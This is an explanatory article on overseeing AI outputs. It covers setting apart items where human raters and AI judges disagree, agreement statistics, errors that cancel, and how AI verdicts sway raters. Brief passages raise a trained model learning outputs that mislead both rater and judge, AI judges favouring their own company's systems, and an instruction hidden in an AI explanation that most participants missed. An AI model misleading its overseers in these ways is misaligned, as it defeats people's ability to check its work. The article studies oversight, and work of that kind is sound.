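# When human raters and AI judges disagree: using the disputed items as a separate subset for oversight

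## What the disagreement subset is and why one might separate it

Companies that build AI models use human raters and AI judges to check whether the models' outputs are accurate and safe. Human raters, usually paid non-specialists working online, read outputs and label them. AI judges are models that do the same task on a much larger scale. When a rater and a judge work separately on the same output, they sometimes give it different labels. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) calls the outputs on which they differ a disagreement subset. A developer could keep this subset apart from the rest of the batch, send it to experts first, and report its results on their own. If two readers with different weaknesses disagree, at least one of them has probably made a mistake, so an expert's time may do more good there than on outputs nobody questions.

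### An oversight pipeline from end to end

In a Google DeepMind fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), human raters and an AI judge each assessed the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini had given to real users. The raters were 475 people from Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and they could search the web. Each sentence got about five and a half ratings on average, and the most common rating became the human label. The AI judge was a version of Gemini that the researchers had trained for the task. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched for evidence, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and the majority verdict, excluding badly formatted runs, became the AI label.

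The study scored the human label and the AI judge against a third set of labels, which it treated as correct. Each of these reference labels was again a majority vote, this time of three people from a different pool with specific training in fact-checking. Measured against them, the human label was right on 80.6% of sentences and the AI judge on 87.7%. Single human ratings were right only 75.1% of the time. The "human" side of a human-AI disagreement is therefore often the combined vote of a few raters, and a different voting rule would change which sentences count as disputed.

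Outside research, a developer rarely has reference labels for a whole batch, and if it did, it would have little need for the raters or the judge. It can buy a limited number of careful, expensive expert labels for items it selects. Reference labels are also somebody's judgement and can be wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a check on such labels. Human readers who could not see the benchmark's labels reviewed items that, according to those labels, at least one of two AI judges had got wrong.

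Developers use the labels for training, evaluation and monitoring. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, the developer rewards a model for outputs that raters prefer, so a wrong label can reward the model for a mistake. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that errors raters make under time pressure can end up in the trained system this way. In evaluation, the labels are combined into a score, so errors in opposite directions may cancel out. But in monitoring, a single wrong label can let a harmful action through.

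A *disputed item* is one that the human rater and the AI judge, working separately, label differently. An *agreed item* is one that they label the same, whether or not the label is correct. Comparing the two labels for each item is enough to sort a batch into these groups, so no reference label is needed.

It matters that the human rater and the AI judge grade each item separately. Laura Dietz, in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, describes the common arrangement in which a person sees the judge's score first and then corrects it. People anchor on the score and, under time pressure, accept it with little scrutiny. Disagreements then become rarer even though neither the person nor the judge has become more accurate. Grading independently avoids this but, as Dietz also points out, leaves the person without support on a hard and tiring task.

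### What human-AI disagreement gets confused with

Disagreement between human raters and an AI is distinct from disagreement among the raters, though the two tend to occur on the same texts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies themselves and had 13 language models do the same under identical written instructions. In the seven studies where the three human coders agreed best, the models matched a given coder on about 89% of texts when the other two coders agreed with each other, and on 66% when those two disagreed. An AI can also disagree with raters who are unanimous. Shi and colleagues report 77 questions on which three raters all gave the same answer but four out of five attempts by the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 supported a different one.

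Disagreement among AI judges is easier to collect, because no person has to read anything. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses it to decide where experts should improve the written instructions for labelling. This disagreement tracks human difficulty to some extent. Nakamura and colleagues measured disagreement among their models on a scale from 0, when all models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. In the same seven studies with better human agreement, it was 0.075 on texts where the human coders were unanimous and 0.250 where they were not.

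Comparing AI judges only with each other picks out a different set of items than also comparing them with human raters. Atasoy and colleagues took existing human labels for whether 235 news summaries stuck to the facts in their articles, and compared them with the verdicts of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The three labels did not all match on 41 summaries. The two models differed from each other on 20 of these. On the other 21, they agreed with each other but not with the human label, so a developer who compared only the models would have missed about half of the subset.

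Another signal is low AI confidence. A developer can measure confidence by asking the model how sure it is, or by running it many times and counting how often the answer repeats. Many systems use such scores for routing, which means deciding for each item whether a human or an AI labels it. But an AI judge can be confident and wrong on an item that a human gets right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), the human majority was right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on 85 of 952 test items. Routing by confidence could not pick those items out, because the model's confidence was distributed similarly across its right and wrong answers. The combined labels were only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI's alone.

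A judge can also have low confidence on items where it agrees with the human majority. Jain and colleagues singled out the 280 sentences on which their judge was least confident. The judge was right on 60.5% of these and the human majority on 71.3%. Because those percentages add up to 131.8, both must have been right on at least 31.8% of the sentences, or about 89. The judge and the human majority agreed on those sentences, so a disagreement subset would have excluded them.

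Confidence scores have one practical advantage over disagreement, because they are available before a human rates the item. If raters see a random 5% of a model's outputs, a developer can't observe which of the other 95% would have been disputed. Separating the disputed items can therefore reduce the number of expert labels needed, but not the number of ordinary ratings. For unrated outputs, a developer has to predict disagreement, and prediction is so far weak. In *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment* (Ehara, 2026), the best method scored about 0.61 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

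### The arithmetic of a yes/no task

When two parties disagree on a yes/no question, one must be right and the other wrong, which *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) uses as a step in a proof ("In disagreement, exactly one agent is correct"). A human rater might be right 80% of the time and an AI judge 88% of the time, close to the figures in the DeepMind study. If their errors are independent, meaning the AI is no more or less likely to err when the human does, we can multiply the probabilities. Both are then right on 0.80 × 0.88 = 70.4% of items. Only the AI is right on 0.20 × 0.88 = 17.6%, only the human on 0.80 × 0.12 = 9.6%, and both are wrong on 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4%.

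The disputed items are the two middle groups, 27.2% of the batch. The AI is right on 17.6 of those 27.2 points, or about 65%. In general, for human accuracy $h$ and AI accuracy $a$,

$$P(\text{AI right} \mid \text{disputed}) = \frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h) + h(1-a)}.$$

So a judge that is 88% accurate overall is only 65% accurate on the subset, just because the subset is limited to items where it disagrees with a fairly accurate human. Of every 1,000 items, the AI gets 120 wrong, and 96 of those errors are among the 272 disputed items. The other 24 are among the 728 agreed items.

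Adjudication means having a further reader, panel or procedure settle a disputed item. With perfect adjudication, 97.6% of the final labels would be correct, because the only errors left would be on items that both the human and the AI got wrong. If the adjudicator picks the right side in a fraction $q$ of disputes, overall accuracy is $0.704 + 0.272q$. At $q = 0.9$, accuracy is about 94.9%. At $q = 0.65$, it is 88%, the same as taking the AI's label every time, and an adjudicator less accurate than this makes the final labels worse than the AI's alone.

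Shi and colleagues call the share of items on which only the human is right the "opportunity", because switching to the human label there corrects an AI error. They call the share on which only the AI is right the "risk". An imaginary "oracle" that picks a correct label whenever either source has one would be more accurate than the better source by the smaller of these two shares, here 9.6 points. Their own data, with three raters per item and Sonnet as the AI, cover 3,957 items on subjects such as deception by AI systems and unsafe actions by a household robot.

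| Outcome (% of items) | Worked example, independent errors | Shi and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70.4 | 49.8 | 41.0 |
| Only the AI right | 17.6 | 15.5 | 27.9 |
| Only the human right | 9.6 | 12.7 | 8.9 |
| Both wrong | 2.4 | 22.0 | 22.2 |
| Ceiling with a perfect choice between the two | 97.6 | 78.0 | 77.8 |

The measured ceilings are much lower than 97.6%. Much of the difference is because Shi and colleagues deliberately chose harder tasks, on which models still fail. Humans and AIs also make errors on the same items more often than they would if their errors were independent.

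When there are more than two possible labels, as in many of the tasks behind the last two columns, the rater and the judge can disagree and both be wrong. Ehara's sentences, for example, are each labelled with one of six levels of difficulty for learners of English. If the reference label is the third level, the rater may say the second and the judge the fourth. An adjudicator who may only choose between those two answers will also be wrong. Suppose that wrong answers in the worked example are spread evenly and independently over the five wrong levels. Two wrong answers would then match one time in five, so of the 2.4% of items that both get wrong, about 0.5 percentage points would be agreed and 1.9 disputed. On a real scale, errors cluster near the right level, so they would match more often. Of the 77 questions on which three unanimous raters disagreed with Sonnet, apparently neither side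 was right on 42, while the raters were right on 21 and the model on 14.

### The argument for separating the subset

One can write the case for separate treatment as five premises and a conclusion.

1. **Averages hide what happens on disputed items.** These items are a minority of the batch. In the worked example, if the AI's accuracy on them fell by ten points and nothing else changed, its overall accuracy would fall by less than three.
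2. **Expert labels are worth more there.** With independent errors, 100 expert labels on disputed items would correct about 35 mistakes by the AI judge. The same number would correct about 12 on a random sample and about 3 on agreed items.
3. **Someone can settle the disputes.** This requires that the item has a right answer, and that some reader or procedure finds it more reliably than the rule of always siding with the AI.
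4. **Developers can bound the errors that both raters share.** A shared error, an item that the human and the AI both label wrongly in the same way, looks like any other agreed item. Finding out how many there are means checking some agreed items too. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) did a version of this with two AI judges: its authors reviewed all 530 cases on which the judges differed, and 100 random cases on which they did not.
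5. **The signal survives optimisation.** Developers train models on labels like these. The premise is that after such training a dispute still points to likely errors, and that the model has not simply learned to produce outputs which mislead the rater and the judge alike.

*Conclusion:* developers should set disputed items apart, examine them first and report results on them separately.

The parts of the conclusion depend on different premises. Premise 1 is enough to justify separate reporting, which takes almost no extra work once both sets of labels exist. Examining the disputed items first is a decision about where to spend money, and justifying it requires premises 2 and 3. Someone who accepts those could still reject premise 4 and treat the subset as a handy list of mistakes to fix, not as evidence about the quality of the rest of the batch. Premise 5 matters most to a developer who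 watches the subset shrink from one model version to the next. The shrinkage probably means that the model or the judge has improved if the premise holds, but otherwise the errors may have moved into the agreed items, which reviewers don't examine first.

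## What agreement scores measure and what they hide

Premise 1 is that averages, mostly agreement scores, hide what happens on disputed items. A developer who checks an AI judge against human raters usually publishes a single percentage agreement, Cohen's kappa or correlation for the whole batch. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of AI judges in medicine, identifies these three measures as the widely reported ones.

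### Three ways to score agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items that the rater and the judge label the same, so 90% agreement means 10% of the batch is disputed. Some agreement comes from chance, though. If 95% of outputs are harmless, a judge that always answers "harmless" will agree with a perfect rater 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance:

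$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect by chance if the rater and the judge each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose a rater and a judge each call 90 of 100 answers correct and 10 incorrect. They agree that 85 are correct and 5 are incorrect, and differ on the other 10. Then $p_o = 0.90$ and $p_e = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so kappa is $0.08 / 0.18$, or about 0.44. If each had instead called 50 correct and 50 incorrect, and they still differed on 10, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. Both cases have ten disputed items, but kappa is lower in the first because the judge missed half of the answers the rater called incorrect, compared with a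 tenth in the second.

When a label is very rare, a few disputed items can determine the score. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one measure. Its kappa was only −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred, even though raw agreement was high. A developer would learn more from reading the few disputed items than from either kappa or raw agreement.

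It is also easy to make a misleading comparison between percent agreement and kappa. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. They report that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48 and attribute the gap to chance, but chance probably explains only part of it. The labels are "first answer", "second answer" and "tie". If these are about equally common, chance agreement is a third, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because their percentage leaves out items that the human called a tie and their kappa apparently does not. Their figures for JudgeBench, where one of two answers is objectively correct, are easier to interpret. GPT-4o matched the reference label on 66.7% of items, with a kappa of 0.31.

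Correlation is used for scores rather than labels. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the rater's, not whether they are equal. A judge that marks every essay two points below the rater has a correlation of 1 and a percentage agreement of zero. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, also reports the average distance between the judge's grades and the human grades, and a kappa for pass/fail decisions.

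### Opposite errors that cancel

Suppose an AI judge and a human rater both grade 500 coding answers and 500 medical answers. In this example the human is always right, and passes 70% of each set. The judge wrongly passes 10% of the coding answers and wrongly fails 10% of the medical ones.

| | Rater passes | Judge passes | Disputed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 coding answers | 350 | 400 | 50, all too lenient |
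| 500 medical answers | 350 | 300 | 50, all too harsh |
| All 1,000 | 700 | 700 | 100 |

Agreement is 90%, and average bias (the judge's pass rate minus the rater's) is zero. Kappa is 0.76, the same as for a judge that made 50 lenient and 50 harsh errors at random across both subjects. But this judge passes 50 of the 150 faulty coding answers and fails one in seven of the good medical answers. Sorting the 100 disputed items by subject would reveal both faults.

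The cancellation also depends on the batch having equal numbers of coding and medical answers. With 900 coding answers and 100 medical ones, the same judge would make 90 lenient errors and 10 harsh ones, so its pass rate would be 8 percentage points too high. The effects of AI assistance can cancel in a similar way when it makes people more accurate on some items and less accurate on others.

Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found opposite errors like these in a medical test. Patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven, and clinicians score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). GPT-5 scored 597 drawings, about 100 at each level, and came within one point of the human score on 92% of them. But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a human score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 with a human score of 5. These errors almost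 cancel when the scores are averaged. GPT-5 matched the human score on only 35% of the 0s and 22% of the 5s. Adding thirty scored examples to the prompt raised these figures to 41% and 52%.

It is less clear how much harm this would do. The study treats a score of 3 or below as a sign of cognitive impairment, so scoring a 0 as 1 or a 5 as 4 would not change that classification. These errors would matter mainly to a clinic that uses the finer scale.

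Breaking a score down by category can reveal faults of this kind. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of chatbot replies to users with psychosis, three judges had overall kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 with the human consensus, but kappas on single safety criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, judges had kappas of about 0.8 overall, but agreement ranged from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. A breakdown only works if the developer has already thought of the right category, while someone reading the disputed items can notice a pattern that nobody had thought to check.

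Inconsistent human labels can also hide a judge's faults. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Sonnet label items from MNLI, a dataset in which five people each decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters.

| MNLI items | People with each other | Sonnet with the human majority |
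|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree (58% of items) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| People most divided (16% of items) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The items that divided people lowered the overall human score much more than Sonnet's, which makes Sonnet look as good as a person overall. Elangovan and colleagues also simulated a labeller that chose at random. When enough items divided people, it appeared to agree with the human majority better than people agreed with each other.

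Comparing Sonnet's score with 1.00 is slightly unfair, because selecting items on which five people agree guarantees a perfect human score. A sixth person would probably have disagreed with the other five on some of them too. But Sonnet differed from the unanimous humans on 11% of these items, and the overall score of 0.72 doesn't show which ones. These are the disputed items on which Sonnet is most likely to be wrong, since low agreement elsewhere may just mean that an item has no single right answer.

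In a simpler example from the same study, Mistral Large graded the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5 and had an alpha of 0.49 with human experts. That score doesn't show that the model never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the experts' median score was 5 on over 24% of the summaries. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for items with different levels of human consensus. This is close to separating the disputed items, except that it sorts by disagreement among people.

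### When an average is enough

A developer often needs only a mean or a ranking. When ranking six chatbots by how much people prefer them, errors on single items have little effect on the result as long as they fall evenly on all six.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) offers evidence for this reply and also shows its limits. It mainly compares two pools of human raters, so it doesn't measure human-AI disagreement. It uses MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. On 2,885 of these comparisons, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. Even on these items, the pools gave different labels 23.6% of the time, counting cases where only one pool called a tie, and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet the experts' labels and the crowdworkers' labels produced identical rankings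 of the six models. The two groups' rankings were also identical on MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and recruited experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 items.

Jha calls 9.2% a floor, arguing that unanimous items are easier than the rest. Whether it is a floor depends on how split pools are counted. If a split pool counts as a tie, opposite winners can occur only where both pools are unanimous, so the same items, about 265 of them, make up 2.5% of the full dataset. Under another rule for split pools, the figure is 29.8%.

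The rankings matched partly because there were few models. Switching pools moved each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbours in the ranking swap places when the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them, and that difference had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The closest pair, 0.8 points apart, had a 38% chance of swapping but did not. Jha calculated that with ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, the gaps would shrink to 2.2 points and the probability that at least one model changes place would be 0.86. With twenty models, it would be 0.9997.

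These probabilities are rougher than they look. Jha trusts the method because it gives 28% for six models, which matches the result of resampling the real items. But the 28% assumes even gaps of 4 points, and four of the five real gaps are under 3. The same calculation with the real gaps gives about 60%, so the match may be partly a coincidence. The probability of 0.86 also includes cases as mild as two neighbouring models swapping while the other 44 pairs stay in order. The general point still seems safe, because models with closer scores need a smaller shift to change places.

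*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tests human-AI disagreement directly. Five AI judges assessed 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous chatbot answers. Han and Kim then ranked nine systems by the users' votes and by each judge's verdicts.

| AI judge | Kappa with the votes | Pairs of systems out of order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
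| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 |

All five kappas are low, partly because each comparison has only one user's vote, and users are inconsistent. Two judges still ranked the systems in almost the same order as the voters did. So the reply is right for some judges, but a developer could hardly have identified those judges from kappas of 0.22 and 0.27.

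Errors cancel out in a ranking only when they are unrelated to which system wrote the answer. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite all favoured their own company's systems more than the voters did, and Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's. Collecting more verdicts doesn't remove this bias. The voters had a clear preference on 23 pairs of systems, and on 8 of those Opus did not reliably pick the same winner with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

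A mean is easier to repair, if the developer knows the judge's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its raw score is correct only when exactly 75% of the answers are right. If a model improves from 50% to 90%, the judge's score goes from 60% to 84%, so a gain of 40 points looks like 24. Let $q_1$ be the share of right answers that the judge accepts, $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects, and $\hat{p}$ the raw score. The corrected score is

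$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

A developer can estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a sample that humans have also labelled. The correction fails if the judge's error rates differ between the models being compared. Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that using one set of rates for both models can then make the worse one look better.

The judge in the coding and medical example would cause this. Over the whole batch, it accepts one in six wrong answers and rejects one in fourteen right ones. Suppose a developer uses those rates to correct the scores of a coding assistant that is right 70% of the time and a medical assistant that is right 75% of the time. The corrected scores are 83% for the coding assistant and 62.5% for the medical one. The developer has to look at where the disputes are to find out that the rates differ between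 coding and medical answers.

### Uses that depend on single items

In "best-of-n" selection, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a judge scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score, so no averaging takes place. Landesberg (2026) tested this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using GPT-5 to judge four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all the answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest achieved 21.0% of the possible gain, on a scale where 0% is a random choice and 100% is the best of the four every time. The judge picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for guessing.

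The overall correlation can be much higher than the correlation within a prompt because it also counts differences between prompts. Suppose the two answers to one prompt are worth 0.9 and 0.8, and the two answers to another are worth 0.3 and 0.2. A judge that gives 0.85 to both of the first pair and 0.25 to both of the second has a correlation of 0.99 with the true values, but its scores cannot show which answer to either prompt is better. In Landesberg's data, 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so it gave the same score to two answers 67% of the time.

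Easy items made the judge look even better. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt's set, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain rose to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart.

The reference scores came with the dataset, not from new human votes, so this is only indirect evidence about disputes between people and AI. The size of the problem also varies a lot by judge. In a smaller test with 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and achieved 69.4% of the possible gain, while Llama 3.3 70B achieved 18.6%. Changing the form of the question also helped GPT-5, whose share of the possible gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2% when it chose directly between two answers instead of scoring each separately. But in a stricter best-of-four test with a fixed budget, direct comparison did worse than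 separate scoring.

Monitoring, routing and reinforcement learning from human feedback also use labels one at a time. It is reasonable to infer that errors which cancel out in a ranking still do harm in training, but neither Jha nor Landesberg trained a model to test this.

Checking a judge against human labels also depends on single items, and Jha did test that use. Three open-weight models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, judged samples of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. On items where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, it agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points for the three judges. Over all items the gaps were smaller, at 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and for two of the judges the confidence interval reached zero. Answer order had a much larger effect,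 since swapping the answers reversed the verdict on between 24% and 45% of items. If the judges do agree more with crowdworkers, a developer who compares such a judge with experts will find slightly more disputed items than one who compares it with crowdworkers, and some of them will be different items.

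## Assistance effects that help on some items and hurt on others

A developer can show the AI judge's verdict to the human rater and keep the rater's final answer, instead of collecting two separate labels. If these answers are no more accurate overall than unassisted ones, the verdict may have had no effect, or raters may have followed it often and gained about as much accuracy where the judge was right as they lost where it was wrong. Average accuracy over the whole batch looks the same in both cases.

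### What a verdict can change

In the worked example with independent errors, only the AI is right on 17.6% of items and only the human on 9.6%. Suppose the raters form their own opinion of each item and then see the AI's verdict. Where the two already agree, the verdict gives them no reason to change their minds, so assume for now that they never do. Any change in accuracy then comes from the disputed items. Let $\alpha$ be the rate at which raters switch to the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and $\beta$ the rate at which they switch when only they are right. The change in accuracy is

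$$\Delta = \alpha \cdot P(\text{only AI right}) - \beta \cdot P(\text{only human right}).$$

With $\alpha = 0.30$ and $\beta = 0.55$, raters correct their own mistakes on $0.30 \times 17.6 = 5.3\%$ of items and give up right answers on $0.55 \times 9.6 = 5.3\%$. Accuracy stays at 80%, even though raters change more than one label in ten because of the verdicts.

If raters switch to the AI's answer at the same rate $s$ whether or not the AI is right, their accuracy changes by $s$ times the gap between the AI's accuracy and theirs, here $8s$ points. A rater who settled every dispute by tossing a coin would gain 4 points. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that raters can tell good advice from bad, because anyone who sometimes follows a more accurate adviser will improve. The same habit lowers accuracy on items where the AI is less accurate than the rater.

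### How often people switch

Measuring $\alpha$ and $\beta$ directly requires people to answer before they see the AI's verdict. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people did this. Each person read data about 15 university students, predicted which ones would drop out, saw an AI's prediction, and answered again. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% if it was wrong. Accuracy rose 6.8 points, from 65.5% to 72.3%. The paper's test statistic implies that about 12.4% of answers went from wrong to right and 5.6% from right to wrong.

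The study also supports the assumption about agreed items. After the AI confirmed their answer, people abandoned it in only 0.68% of cases. They also spent about half as long on the final answer when the AI agreed with them. When the researchers hid an instruction in the AI's explanation on one such item, 87% of participants missed it. So people are unlikely to notice a mistake that they share with the AI.

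A more persuasive explanation can make people switch to the AI's answer more often, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who read a written explanation switched on 76.7% of disputes where the AI was right and 73.3% where it was wrong, so they followed the AI almost regardless of whether it was right. These figures come from a small subgroup.

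*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) is broader, with ten datasets and over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. It mainly compares AI advice with a procedure in which a second person breaks ties, but it also splits the results by whether the person and the AI disagreed. The AI alone was right in 21% of cases, and people switched to its answer in 34% of those. The person alone was right in 13% of cases, and people kept their answer in 80% of those. The formula gives a gain of $0.34 \times 21 - 0.20 \times 13$, or about 4.5 percentage points.

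Their accuracy figures imply a smaller gain, of about 3 points. Part of the difference may be that answers on agreed items also changed. In the two colonoscopy datasets, doctors made their second diagnosis at least two weeks after the first, so some changes were probably ordinary inconsistency, unrelated to the AI. In four datasets, different people worked with and without the AI, so Berger and colleagues estimated the switching rates by comparing the groups and counted impossible values as zero. These tasks also differ from most rating of AI outputs, so the rates may not apply there.

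Over-reliance means following an AI's wrong answer when the person would have done better alone, so $\beta$ measures it. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), researchers can't separate the effect of the advice from a mistake the person would have made anyway unless they know how the person would have answered alone.

Even with that information, whether people rely on an AI too much or too little depends on the definition of reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as how often people follow the AI when it disagrees with them, and compares this with what a rational person would do. The raters in the worked example follow the AI in 39% of disputes. If nothing distinguishes one disputed item from another, they should follow it every time, because it is right in 65% of disputes.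 So they rely on it too little by this definition, even though they accept its wrong answer on more than half of the items where they had been right.

Guo and colleagues separate two sources of loss. Always following the AI would add 8 points, while following it in a random 39% of disputes would add about 3. The raters gained nothing, so they lost about 5 points by following it too seldom and 3 by following it on the wrong items. A developer could reduce the first loss by telling raters how accurate the AI is. To reduce the second, raters need help judging individual items.

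### Verdicts, reasoning and evidence in the DeepMind study

Jain and colleagues tested different kinds of assistance on their fact-checking task. They first routed sentences by the AI judge's confidence. Humans labelled the 280 sentences with confidence of 0.62 or below, and the AI labelled the rest. The human majority did better than the AI on those 280 sentences, so routing raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%.

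They then asked whether the AI could help people on these sentences even though it was less accurate than they were. Ten separate groups of about 72 people each worked under different conditions. One group had no help, and the others saw various combinations of the AI's search results, the quotations it had picked as evidence, its reasoning, its verdicts and its confidence. One of these groups saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate.

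| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The figures are for individual ratings, which is why the unassisted group is below the 71.3% that the human majority scored in the first experiment. The 45% can be calculated from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5%.

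Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts together raised overall accuracy by 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant. This overall change combined a gain of about 15 points where the AI was right with a loss of about 16 where it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence to the display did not prevent the loss. Where the AI was wrong, raters who saw only its overall verdict and confidence also did significantly worse than unassisted raters.

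Splitting items by whether the AI was right requires reference labels and differs from splitting them by disagreement. The "AI right" column mixes disputed sentences with the many on which rater and AI already agreed, which dilutes the effect. But the final labels are only "accurate" or "inaccurate", so the disputed share can be calculated. Where the AI was right, the 28.7% of unassisted ratings that were wrong must have disagreed with it. Assistance with reasoning and verdicts removed 14.7 of those 28.7 points, so $\alpha$ was about 0.51. Where the AI was wrong, the 61.5% of unassisted ratings that were right must have disagreed with it. Assistance lowered that figure to 45%, so $\beta$ was about 0.27. Both estimates again depend on the assumption that ratings did not change on items where rater and AI already agreed.

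| | Only AI right | Only human right | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 17.6% | 9.6% | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0 points |
| Spillner and colleagues | about 26% | about 16% | 0.48 | 0.34 | +6.8 |
| Berger and colleagues | 21% | 13% | 0.34 | 0.20 | +4.5 by the formula |
| Jain and colleagues, 280 sentences | about 17% | about 24% | 0.51 | 0.27 | +2.5 |

By this estimate, the DeepMind raters were at least as good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones as the people in the other studies. They gained less from assistance because routing had selected sentences on which the AI was usually wrong when it and the rater disagreed. Assistance that helps on a whole batch can therefore fail on the items humans still label.

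Showing raters evidence without the AI's reasoning or verdict came closest to helping without hurting. It raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and made no significant difference where the AI was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). This is probably because the AI can find a useful quotation but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and raters who don't see the conclusion can still use the quotation. Evidence can also correct mistakes that the rater and the AI share, so the assumption about agreed items suits a bare verdict better than it suits evidence. Search results alone and the debate display neither helped significantly where the AI was right nor hurt significantly where it was wrong. Raters may have ignored them.

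The overall gain from evidence had a p-value of 0.023, but it was the only significant result among nine comparisons with the unassisted group. If no kind of assistance had any effect, at least one of nine independent comparisons would produce a p-value that low about one time in five.

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings with evidence so that they could take majority votes. The evidence-assisted majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Using it for those sentences and the AI for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy on the whole set, the study's best result. It is hard to say how much of the rise from 89.3% was due to evidence, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so these raters had more practice, and no unassisted group worked alongside them. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which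 they measured accuracy. The accuracy of the first human majority is uncertain too, since the main text gives 80.6% and an appendix gives 84.7%. Routing by confidence also gained much less in the nine-dataset follow-up by Xu and colleagues.

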